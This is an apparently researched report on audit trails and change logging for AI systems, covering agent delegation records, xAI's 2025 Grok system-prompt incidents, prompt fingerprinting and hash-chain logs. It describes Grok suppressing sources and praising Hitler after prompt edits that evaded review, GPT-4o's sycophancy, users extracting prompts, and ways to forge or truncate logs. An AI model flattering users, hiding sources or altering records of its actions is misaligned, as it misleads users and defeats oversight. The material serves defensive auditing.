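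*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this problem by attribution completeness, the fraction of actions for which a reviewer can recover the whole chain of responsibility. With the finance agent's IDs missing, the reviewer can trace spans 2 and 4 to Priya but not span 3, so attribution completeness for the three agent actions is 2/3.

Matt Graeber traced a real chain of records in a test in May 2026. An agent had sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address on his behalf. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, needed three of Microsoft's logs to reconstruct the event:

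| Log | What it showed | Link to the mailbox log |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | User, agent ID, recipient, subject | |
| Requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data | The exact request, and the network address it came from | Token ID and request ID |
| Sign-ins | The agent's name and the permissions in its token | Token ID |

The mailbox log alone would have misled an investigator, because it contained the network address of one of Microsoft's machines. The sign-in log had no field showing that the agent was acting for a user. Graeber inferred this from two other fields after testing each kind of agent sign-in to see what records it left.

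A token ID shows which actions used the same token, but one token can serve several requests, and a long task can use many tokens. Priya might authorize an agent to chase unpaid invoices for a month, with a new workflow every morning. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that ordinary logs record each action correctly but can't show which actions belonged to the same delegation. The records would need an identifier for Priya's original authorization and another for each morning's run.

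Other researchers want the record to explain why the system allowed the action. *SARC* (2026) calls for recording the full chain from the user down, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the overlap of rights at that moment, and the result of every rule the system checked. Recording both agents helps a reviewer trace an error to its source. If the finance agent read the wrong file because the assistant requested it, replacing the finance agent would not fix the problem.

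NIST has so far mostly asked questions about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing standards to agents. The project would link each agent to particular users and each action to the agent that took it, and would track the prompts and data that led to an action. Candidate standards include OAuth and SPIFFE, a system for giving programs cryptographic identities. NIST asks the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an action back to a human's authorization. The project excludes systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions and, at least at first, agents from untrusted outside sources.

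NIST received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session, still describes the demonstration project as planned, so a reviewer can't yet check a company's agents against a finished NIST guide.

### Whether service accounts are enough

A company with hundreds of service accounts already gives each program an identity, an owner, limited permissions and a log, so it may wonder why AI agents need anything new. Booth and colleagues themselves ask how AI agents differ from other software agents. Existing standards can also describe a chain of actors. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth token exchange can nest one `act` field inside another, so the final token lists everyone who acted.

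*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that treating agents as service accounts brings in the worst practices in managing those accounts, such as long-lived keys and permissions that nobody reviews. This objection is weak, because a company can correct bad practices without inventing a new kind of identity. Its two better points are that an agent chooses its actions while it runs, from inputs its developer never saw, and that it can delegate to other agents. A reviewer can read a payroll program's code to learn which files it will open, but can't do the same for an agent, and so must rely much more on the log.

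Delegation is a problem for the existing standards too. According to *Bounded Agents*, a nested token records the chain but doesn't narrow the rights at each step. If Priya's assistant may read every sales file and asks the finance agent for one invoice, nothing in the standard automatically limits the finance agent to that invoice. *AI Identity* adds that delegation chains have no standard format, which makes them harder to follow from one company's product to another's.

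For an assistant that reads files for one user at a time, existing methods are probably enough if the company applies them properly. Graeber's trace relied on ordinary token and request IDs. For chains of agents, a reviewer can test whether a company's existing methods are enough by picking 20 actions from the end of the chains, such as emails sent or files changed, and trying to trace each one back to a person's request. If the reviewer can trace all 20 with the service-account logs, the company has little reason to buy anything new. Otherwise, the point where each failed trace stops shows which program didn't pass on the identifiers.

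## Recording configuration changes: the Grok prompt edits of 2025

An audit trail can link an assistant's answer to the employee who asked and the files it read, but still not explain the answer. The answer also depends on how the system was configured at that moment, especially on the system prompt. Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain why its chatbot Grok was giving strange answers on the social network X, and each time the company blamed text that had got into Grok's instructions.

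### The three incidents

In February, an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions. eWeek reports that these included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking for confirmation, and that code reviewers missed it. xAI removed the line after users complained. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," Babuschkin wrote, according to Fortune (2025), because users could see the prompts. But users had caught a change that reviewers should have caught before it went live.

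On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late the next day, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

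The worst incident came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to a "code path" upstream of the bot restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the full statement, in which xAI listed the instructions and said it disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, some 16 hours after the update. xAI blamed three lines in particular. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply "just like a human". xAI said these lines led Grok to go along with hate speech already in the thread.

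### Why a prompt needs the same controls as code

xAI identified the three lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and seeing how the answers change. Nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on the same system. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt was the whole explanation, since other companies' models could not be pushed into racism by a small edit. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts*, quotes this objection and considers it astute. It doesn't make the prompt harmless, though. If a model's training determines how far a line of text can push it, a company has to test each new line on each model that will receive it.

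A system prompt line can also do damage without being offensive. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make the changes easier to review and audit.

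Standards are starting to treat prompts as configuration. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires version control for an AI system's assets and an audit trail that covers how prompts are managed. It recommends, but does not require, a log of changes to system prompts and other model settings, and the ability to restore a known good state. NIST's general control for configuration changes, CM-3, fits prompts well enough. Under the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organization decides which types of change it controls, reviews each proposed change, documents the decision and keeps a record of the change.

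### What xAI disclosed

A reviewer would expect to find the following facts in the record of any change. The table shows which of them xAI made public.

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added | Yes, after users had extracted it | No, only a general description | Yes |
| Author | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | No | No |
| Reason | The employee thought it would help | No | No |
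| Review | Reviewers missed it | Someone got around it | No |
| Permission used | No | No | No |
| Time live | No | About 3:15 a.m. | About 11 p.m. |

xAI never said outright that an employee made the May edit, although it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Grok told users that "some rogue employee" was responsible, as VentureBeat reports, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt. Even the time is uncertain. xAI gave it as "PST", and California was on daylight time in May. If the company simply meant local time, the edit happened at 10:15 UTC; if it meant standard time, at 11:15.

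The most important missing detail is which permission allowed the change, because each way around a review needs a different repair. Perhaps someone could write directly to the running prompt, authors could approve their own changes, an administrator could switch off the review requirement, or somebody used a colleague's account. A reviewer inside xAI could probably have settled the question with an export of the permissions and that night's log. Outsiders can't judge whether the "additional checks" xAI promised closed the right gap.

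Babuschkin said of the February edit both that the employee asked nobody for confirmation and that reviewers missed the line. This leaves unclear whether someone looked at the change and failed to see the problem, or xAI's process let it go live before anyone had looked. A record of who approved the change and when would show which happened.

### Would the remedies have worked?

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to its review process, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

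| | February edit | May edit | July update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | Detect | Detect, if published automatically | Explain, after xAI added the missing text |
| Added review | Prevent | Prevent, if nobody could bypass it | Prevent, if reviewers saw the assembled prompt |
| Constant monitoring | Probably nothing | Detect | Detect |

Publishing prompts prevents a bad edit only if the prospect of being seen deters its author and the public copy is complete. xAI's public copy was incomplete in July 2025. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that users had noticed new published instructions, including one to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Relying on the published prompts, Willison first guessed that these lines had caused Grok's outburst. He corrected himself on July 12, after xAI blamed text that did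 not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts.

Review was the only remedy that could have stopped all three changes, but it had to meet strict conditions. To stop the May edit, the system's settings had to make the deployment pipeline the only subject that could publish a prompt, and make it reject any prompt that a second person hadn't approved. In July, the harmful lines were already somewhere in the code, so a reviewer who read only the update's changes might have missed them. The reviewer needed to read the prompt as the model would receive it.

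Monitoring works best on obvious failures, such as answering a question about baseball by talking about South Africa. It is less likely to catch a chatbot that silently skips certain sources, because the answers look normal. The response can also be slow. By its own account, xAI noticed the July replies in the morning and began investigating at once, but it did not disable the bot until 3:13 p.m., more than three hours later. xAI did not say whether the round-the-clock team existed by then, or whether anyone on it had permission to switch Grok off.

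### What xAI has published since

xAI did use the repository. On July 15, 2025, it changed Grok 4's prompts to stop the model from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) links to the published edit. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts there for several Grok products. Of the eight developers it compared, only xAI and Anthropic published any.

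The repository then seems to have stopped receiving updates. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed the latest change as six months old. xAI edited its prompts often in 2025, so the public copy was probably out of date, though xAI may have left the prompts unchanged for those six months.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company's current safety policy, names system prompts as one of its safeguards against harmful requests. So an unauthorized edit could remove a safeguard as well as embarrass the company. The policy promises least privilege, regular reviews of access, and alerts based on public comments on X. The parts on safety and security measures don't mention who approves a prompt change or whether xAI will publish it.

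### The items to track

A log of prompt changes would still miss many changes in a model's behavior. Testers found in April 2025 that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt since removing the February edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that further training or some other control on the output may be the cause. At least seven items belong in the change log.

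| Item | Example of a change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new line about late parcels | The whole text, including parts added by other programs |
| Model version | The provider points the name "latest" at a new model | The exact version |
| Sampling settings | More randomness in the choice of words, or a shorter maximum answer | Each value |
| Safety filters | A filter blocks only the most extreme messages | Which filters are on, and their thresholds |
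| Retrieval sources | A new folder of help articles | The folders, and the version of the index |
| Tool permissions | The limit for immediate refunds rises from $50 to $200 | The permitted actions and limits |
| Routing | Questions about pictures go to a different model | The rule, and the model that answered each request |

Changes to default settings are configuration changes too, even when they seem to be only a matter of convenience. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Users found the answers less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. Two other changes around the same time each affected different users at different times, so the problem looked like a general decline. A change log therefore needs to show which users received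 each change.

Routing is becoming more complicated. In October 2026, Musk announced that xAI's Grok Bot would use models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, depending on which was likely to give the best outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). If such a bot gives a harmful answer, a reviewer first needs to establish which company's model wrote it.

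For each change, the log should hold the old and new values, the author, the approver, the reason, and the time the change went live. The old value is easy to forget, but without it nobody can undo the change exactly. (Changes to the log settings belong in the same log, for the reasons that came up with Bedrock.)

### From a complaint to the exact prompt

Return to the retailer's customer-support assistant. A customer complains that it promised a full refund because a parcel came a day late, when the policy is to refund only the delivery fee. The customer's screenshot shows 14:06 UTC on November 12. The change log has two recent entries for the system prompt:

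| | Change 41 | Change 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | "If a parcel is late, offer to refund the delivery fee." | "If a parcel is late, offer a refund." |
| New text | "If a parcel is late, offer a refund." | "If a parcel is late, refund the delivery fee only." |
| Author | Prompt engineer L. Okafor | Prompt engineer L. Okafor |
| Approver | Support lead J. Brandt | Support lead J. Brandt |
| Reason | Shorter answers | Change 41 was ambiguous |
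| Live from | November 10, 16:20 UTC | November 12, 14:00 UTC |
| Fingerprint | 9b40 | e27d |

The timestamps suggest that change 42 was already in force and that the assistant ignored a clear instruction. The retailer can check this because it also stores a hash of the prompt with every request. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one comma gives a different one. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 64 characters, which the table shortens to four.

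The record of the customer's request has the fingerprint 9b40, so the model received the text of change 41 six minutes after the retailer supposedly replaced it. One server had kept the old prompt in memory until it restarted at 14:30. The reviewer now knows that the ambiguous line was in force, and that the log needs a second entry alongside "live from" to record when the last server switched over.

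The fingerprint shows which text the model received, but not whether that text caused the answer. To test this, the retailer can run the customer's conversation 20 times with each version of the prompt, keeping the model version and settings the same. If the assistant promises a full refund 13 times with change 41 and never with the older text, that change almost certainly caused the promise. The test must include the whole conversation, since Grok's July replies depended heavily on earlier posts in a thread.

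Storing the entire prompt with every request would also work, but it would take far more space. A 2,000-word prompt takes up about 12 kilobytes, so a million requests would add 12 gigabytes, while their hashes would add only 32 megabytes. The retailer must still keep one full copy of each distinct prompt, because nobody can work out a text from its hash. Other details also belong in the request record. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, has a requirement to log the exact input and output, the time, the account, where the request came from and the model version.

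The program should compute the fingerprint immediately before calling the model, after all other code has added its part of the prompt. A fingerprint of the approved file would have stayed the same throughout Grok's July incident, because the old instructions were added to the prompt later. The program should leave out anything that varies by design, such as the customer's message or today's date, and record it separately. Otherwise every request gets a new fingerprint, which makes the fingerprints useless for comparison.

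A company that rents its model can fingerprint only the prompt text it writes itself. In August 2025, Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, though he hadn't supplied it. He concluded that OpenAI was probably adding its own hidden instructions. xAI's repository likewise contained text that the company inserts ahead of its API customers' prompts. The retailer can ask its provider to announce changes to such text, but would otherwise notice them only through the assistant's behavior.

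### Comparing the approved and running configurations

With fingerprints in the request records, the retailer can check for unauthorized prompts automatically. Every five minutes, a program compares the fingerprints in use with the approved list and sends an alert if it finds one that isn't listed. This check would have flagged Grok's July prompt within minutes of the first reply after 11 p.m., without relying on anyone to notice what the replies said. It would have caught the May edit too, unless the person who got around the review could also add to the approved list. Different people should therefore have permission to edit the prompt and to add to the approved list.

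The same comparison works for the other six items. The reviewer exports the running settings and compares each value with the latest approved entry in the change log. A difference means someone changed a setting without recording it, or an approved change never took effect.

The check also distinguishes a staff edit from an attack by a user. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) covers a later episode that Grok blamed on prompt injection, meaning outside text that a model treats as instructions. If the fingerprint on the offending replies matched an approved one, no one had altered the standing prompt and the cause was something else, possibly a user's post. If it didn't match, prompt injection would be a wrong or incomplete explanation.

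The public can't use xAI's repository to verify which prompt Grok is running, because the repository holds only what xAI puts there. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically on release. That would prevent honest mistakes, but readers would still have to trust xAI that the published prompt was the one running. Asking the chatbot is also unreliable. One user's attempt with Grok 4 Heavy produced what looked like a refusal, then possibly a display fault, and possibly the prompt of a different Grok model that it had found by searching. An auditor with access to the servers can send a request, read the prompt fingerprint in its record, and compare it with a hash computed from the published text.

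### Emergency changes

Sometimes a company can't wait for a normal review. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its first fix was a quick edit to the system prompt. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) could show what OpenAI had changed only because an outsider had extracted both versions.

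An emergency route for changes should be faster than the usual one but still controlled. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-128 SecCM-CHANGE-7* summarizes the usual arrangement, in which the change skips the routine review, but the company must document it afterward, analyze its effect on security, and have the normal reviewers ratify it by a deadline.

For the retailer, the rules might depend on how risky the action is. The person on call may act alone to switch the assistant off or restore the previous approved prompt, since both are known to be safe. New wording needs a second person, even at 3 a.m., because a tired engineer can easily make things worse. Every emergency change is flagged in the log and expires after 24 hours unless the normal approver accepts it. The approver reviews the change on the next working day by comparing the old and new text, running the tests that the engineer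 skipped, and asking whether there really was an emergency.

A reviewer can check the emergency route by listing every change that went live before its approval. Each should have the emergency flag, a reason and a review within the deadline. A change without the flag bypassed the process, as xAI's May edit did. If 30 of 100 changes in a year were emergencies, the normal review is probably too slow, and staff have learned to avoid it.

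## Which events an audit trail should hold: a 2026 design from Brown University

A reviewer can list a year's emergency changes only if the company recorded both approvals and release times in a form that can be matched. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian argue that many companies can't match them because their records of versions, settings and approvals are scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. The three researchers, all at Brown University, propose a single audit trail for the whole life of a language model and have published a small version in Python.

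### The stages and their events

The trail covers five stages.

| Stage | What the trail should hold | Example of an event type |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licenses of the data, filtering, training setup, decision to release | `Approval` to start a large training run |
| Choice of a base model | Exact version, license, intended and excluded uses, owner | `Attestation` that the license permits the use |
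| Adaptation and evaluation | Dataset versions, training runs, prompts, test results, decision to deploy | `FineTuneStart`, `Evaluation`, `CheckpointSaved` |
| Deployment | Live version and settings, which users get it, who can change it or roll it back | `DeploymentCompleted`, `RolloutChanged`, `ServingConfigChanged` |
| Operation | Requests, filter activity, changes in behavior over time, incidents | `InferenceRequestMetadata`, `GuardrailTriggered`, `IncidentOpened` |

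The retailer with the customer-support assistant fine-tunes somebody else's model, so its own trail would begin at the second stage.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with an invented bank whose assistant answers questions about mortgages. Months after the launch, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable product. The bank needs to know which version was live, which prompt and settings it used, which customers had access to it, and who approved all of this. Every event in the trail carries shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an investigator can filter by deployment, sort by time and read what happened. The bank still has to work out why the assistant gave that advice.

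Three of the event types record human decisions. An `Approval` authorizes something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A `RiskWaiver` permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An `Attestation` is a statement somebody vouches for, such as that the evaluation was complete. Each records the person responsible, the reason, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

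These decisions belong beside the technical records because many faults are visible only when a reviewer compares the two. Suppose the bank's risk committee approves the assistant for 5% of customers, and an engineer later releases it to everyone. The committee's files and the deployment log each look normal on their own. With both in one trail, a reviewer can run a simple search for every release that no earlier approval covers, or for any system that still depends on an expired waiver. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that approval before release could be mandatory for high-risk systems.

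### Emitters, store and auditor interface

An emitter is code that sends events to the trail. The Python version has one that plugs into a common training library and reports the start of a run, its test scores and its saved checkpoints. Another sits in front of the model and records how long each request took, with hashes of the request and the answer. A command-line tool handles human decisions. It prompts for the owner, the reason and the scope, then writes the approval to the same file as the training events.

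The store is append-only, so programs can add records but are not supposed to change old ones. Each record contains a hash of the one before it. The auditor interface consists of some simple filters and a program that checks these hashes.

An audit trail may need records from more than one organization. In a second scenario, a hospital uses a vendor's assistant to draft notes, and some patients with abnormal test results get delayed follow-up. The vendor has the training records, the hospital has the records of use, and both may be reluctant to share everything. The design lets each publish a signed reference to a record, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An outsider can then confirm that the records fit together without reading the confidential parts.

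The Python version shows that a developer can attach the training emitter with a couple of lines of code, and that training events and approvals can share one chain. It covers only part of the design, and Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest without measuring it. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar tool, recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. That is 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list, but a million events would take only 22 seconds of computing. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports 174 microseconds for all its security checks on a request with one tool call, or about 0.02% of a model call that lasts a second. Neither test involved a busy production system, but computing time is still a poor reason not to keep a chained log.

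Ojewale and colleagues admit several limits. The trail shows the order of events but not their causes. A large system can produce millions of records, which are useless without tools to summarize them. Systems with several models and databases need matching record formats. The Python version has no encryption or access control for its log. The researchers also worry about who can read the trail and whether a company might use it to watch its workers.

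A security reviewer would add two more problems. First, the common record format has fields for the time, system, actor and event type, but none for the outcome or network address, both of which AU-3 requires. A company would have to put these in the free-form "details" field, where the programs that write the records may easily omit them. Second, the approval tool asks the user to type the owner's name instead of taking it from the signed-in account.

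### The full event table

The Brown event types cover training and deployment best. They omit failed sign-ins, new keys and changed permissions, which a security reviewer needs to see. The tables below add those events to the design and address the gaps found in the earlier cases.

Every record needs its own ID and the AU-3 contents: event type, time, component, source address, outcome and identity. The second column lists only the additional fields each event needs. Failed attempts need the same fields as successful ones, plus the reason for the failure.

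**Model access**

| Event | Additional fields | Emitted by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in or failed sign-in | Method, such as a security key; error code | Identity service | Who got in, and who tried to? |
| Read, copy or load of the weights | File fingerprint, machine, approval number | Weights storage or serving software | Who could have obtained the model? |
| Export of the weights | Destination, bytes sent, approval number | Network gateway | Did the model leave the company, and who allowed it? |
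| Creation, change or revocation of a key | Key ID (never the key itself), owner, permissions, expiry date | Key service | Who could act in whose name? |
| Change to a role or permission | Subject affected, old and new rights, approver | Identity service | What did the access matrix look like on a given day? |
| Use of emergency access | Reason, end time, later review | Identity service | Was there really an emergency? |

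**API calls**

| Event | Additional fields | Emitted by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Request ID, model requested, model that answered, prompt fingerprint, settings, token counts | Serving endpoint | Which configuration produced this answer? |
| Refused call | Reason, such as an invalid key or a limit on calls | Serving endpoint | Is somebody trying stolen keys? |
| Retrieval | Request ID, document IDs and versions | Retrieval index | What did the model read? |
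| Tool call | Request ID, tool, user, main details such as the refund amount | Tool | What did the assistant do outside the conversation? |
| Filter activation | Request ID, filter version, action taken | Safety filter | Did the safeguard work? |

**Configuration changes**

| Event | Additional fields | Emitted by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a prompt, model, filter or other setting | The old and new values and the other fields that the Grok case called for | Deployment pipeline | What changed before the behavior did? |
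| Release or rollback | Version, share of users, approval number | Deployment pipeline | Who received which version, and when? |
| Approval or waiver | Owner, reason, scope, conditions, expiry date | Approval tool | Who accepted the risk, and on what terms? |
| Incident opened or closed | Evidence consulted, decision, follow-up tasks | Incident tracker | What did the company know, and when? |
| Change to log settings | Old and new values | Log service | From when to when are the records complete? |
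| Reading or export of the log | Search or time range, number of records, destination | Log store | Who has seen private messages, or checked for traces of their own actions? |
| Deletion of log records | Range deleted, person or automatic rule | Log store | Does a missing record mean that nothing happened? |

Wherever possible, the component that carries out an action should also emit the record of it. If the retailer's assistant reports its own refunds, a faulty or manipulated assistant can leave one out, whereas the refund tool can record every refund it pays. The log store should send its deletion records somewhere else, because anyone who can delete records from it could also delete the evidence of having done so.

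Chains of agents need further identifiers, of the kind that came up with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Checks against NIST and OpenTelemetry

NIST's control AU-2 requires an organization to choose which events to log and to justify the choice. According to STIGViewer's *Event Logging*, the organization must also work out what its system can record, consult the other groups that need audit information, and review the choice from time to time. The last column of the tables is a start on the justification. The company probably doesn't need to log an event if nobody can name a question it would help answer.

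In its commentary on AU-2, quoted by Open Security Architecture, NIST tells organizations to consider the separate steps of a distributed transaction. That supports giving retrieval and tool calls their own rows. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AU-2* links the control to items in the payment card industry's security standard, including logging invalid access attempts and access to the audit logs. A retailer that takes cards may already have to record both for its payment systems.

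Under a related control, AU-12, the organization chooses who may select the events that each component logs (STIGViewer's *Audit Record Generation*). The reviewer should find out who that is, because an engineer who can remove "refund" from the refund tool's list of logged events can hide refunds without altering the log store.

The second check is more technical. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for model calls, retrieval and tool calls. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which a reviewer needs when requests are routed among several models. It also has fields for the conversation ID, sampling settings, token counts and error type.

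Three differences from the event table matter for an audit:

- The fields for a model call don't include the person or account that made it. A company has to add the caller itself.
- A retrieval record should contain each document's ID and a relevance score, but no version is required. If someone edits a help article later, the ID alone won't show what the model read.
- The format allows sampling, in which the system keeps only some of the records. This is fine for measuring response times. If the system keeps one call in 100 at random and an intruder makes 40 calls, there is a 67% chance (0.99^40) that none of them is in the log.

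The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that they moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release on August 21. A company can use the field names now, but it should store the version of the conventions with its records in case the names change.

### The logs that OpenAI and Anthropic offer customers

Companies that rent a model can get some of these events from the provider. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists 59 event types. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists 645, many for particular features such as shared documents and coding agents. Comparing the events a reviewer is likely to want is more useful than comparing these totals, because more event types don't necessarily make a better log.

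| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Failed sign-ins and sign-outs | Denied access to chats and files, failed deletions |
| Keys | Created, changed, deleted | Created, changed, deleted |
| Access to a fine-tuned model | Permission for a project created or deleted | Not among the main examples |
| Change to log settings | Yes, as a change to the organization's settings | Yes |
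| Reading the log | No event type | Yes, including which key was used |
| Access by the provider's staff | No event type | Yes |

Both mainly record administrative events. OpenAI has no event type for an individual model call. According to its *Compliance API FAQ*, Anthropic supplies administrative events but no prompts or answers for programs that use an API key. A company therefore has to record its own API calls or, if they go through a cloud service such as Bedrock, get the records from that service.

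OpenAI's records also have gaps. When an administrator changes a setting, the record contains only the requested new value, so the reviewer has to look for the previous change to find the old one. The listed fields include a network address for someone who signed in, but not for an action taken with a key. If a thief uses a stolen key to create another, the log can identify the stolen key but may not show where the thief was.

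Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* is frank about how its records can mislead:

- A "viewed" event means that an app loaded a chat or file. It may have done so in the background, without anyone looking at it.
- When a company's retention policy deletes a chat, the log records no deletion. The absence of a deletion event is therefore no evidence that the chat still exists.
- An event attributed to a user may come from a process that Anthropic ran on the user's behalf.
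- Events about files don't include the file's name. The reviewer can look it up by ID, but only until someone deletes the file.

Anthropic keeps the records for six years, but recording begins only when the customer first turns the feature on. If an administrator later turns it off, the log shows who did so and, after that, only any access by Anthropic's staff. Turning it back on doesn't recover events from the period when it was off.

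An export can miss events that the log contains. If a company downloads each hour's events just after the hour ends, an event that reaches the index late will be in neither that download nor the next. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends overlapping the periods by a few minutes and removing duplicates by ID. The service supplies no total count to check against, so the company should note where each export started and ended and how many records it contained.

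### How a hash chain exposes an edit

All these records are worth little if somebody can quietly change them. A hash chain makes changes visible by calculating each record's fingerprint from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is record number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function. Real systems hash the whole text of the record with a function such as SHA-256. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each record is a number, and H(a, b) is the remainder when 31a + b is divided by 997. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0) = 1.

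The retailer's log has three records of the limit for immediate refunds. The limit was $50 until an administrator raised it to $200 one night. The same administrator put it back to $50 before morning.

- h(1) is the remainder of 31 × 1 + 50 = 81, which is 81.
- h(2) is the remainder of 31 × 81 + 200 = 2,711, which is 717.
- h(3) is the remainder of 31 × 717 + 50 = 22,277, which is 343.

The administrator now wants to hide the night of large refunds by changing the $200 to $50. A checking program recalculates every fingerprint from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match.

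| | Honest log | Record 2 edited | Its fingerprint replaced too | Record 3's fingerprint replaced too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | $50, 81 | $50, 81 | $50, 81 | $50, 81 |
| Record 2 | $200, 717 | $50, 717 | $50, 567 | $50, 567 |
| Record 3 | $50, 343 | $50, 343 | $50, 343 | $50, 678 |
| First mismatch | None | Record 2 | Record 3 | None |

The edit alone is easy to spot, because a $50 limit in record 2 gives 567 and not 717. Replacing that fingerprint moves the mismatch to record 3. But an administrator who can rewrite every later record ends up with a chain that is false and passes the check. The function H isn't secret, and a stronger one wouldn't help, since the administrator can run SHA-256 as well as anyone. (The toy function has a weakness of its own. It has only 997 possible results, so a forger could also look for a different record with the same fingerprint, which is practically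 impossible with SHA-256.)

The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the administrator can't change it. If the security team's copy is 343, a log that ends in 678 must be false. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, has a function that returns the latest fingerprint for this purpose. The company can put the fingerprint in locked storage or in a public log that accepts only additions.

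Deleting the last record takes even less skill. Without record 3, the chain ends at 717 and every remaining fingerprint is still correct. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports a test in which its own log caught edited and forged entries but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms nobody has truncated the trail, but that claim is too strong for the simple chain in their Python version. A reviewer should compare the record count and the last fingerprint with an outside copy.

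How often the company makes that copy also matters. If it makes one every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to rewrite the newest records, and the next copy will then match the false version. For rare and serious events, such as a change to permissions or log settings, the company could send the fingerprint out immediately.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another chained log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A reviewer who sees "tamper-evident" in a product description should still run test actions and compare the log with a second source.

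### Write-once storage or a separate account

A chain shows that someone has tampered with the log, but it doesn't restore lost records. Two common ways to protect records are write-once storage, which prevents changes and deletions until a set date, and a separate account whose administrators have no role in running the AI system.

| Situation | Write-once storage | Separately administered account |
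|---|---|---|
| A production administrator tries to delete a record | The storage refuses | The administrator has no access |
| A log administrator tries to delete a record | The storage refuses | The deletion succeeds |
| Someone stops new records from arriving | No protection | No protection |
| The log contains a customer's password by mistake | It stays until the set date | A log administrator can remove it |

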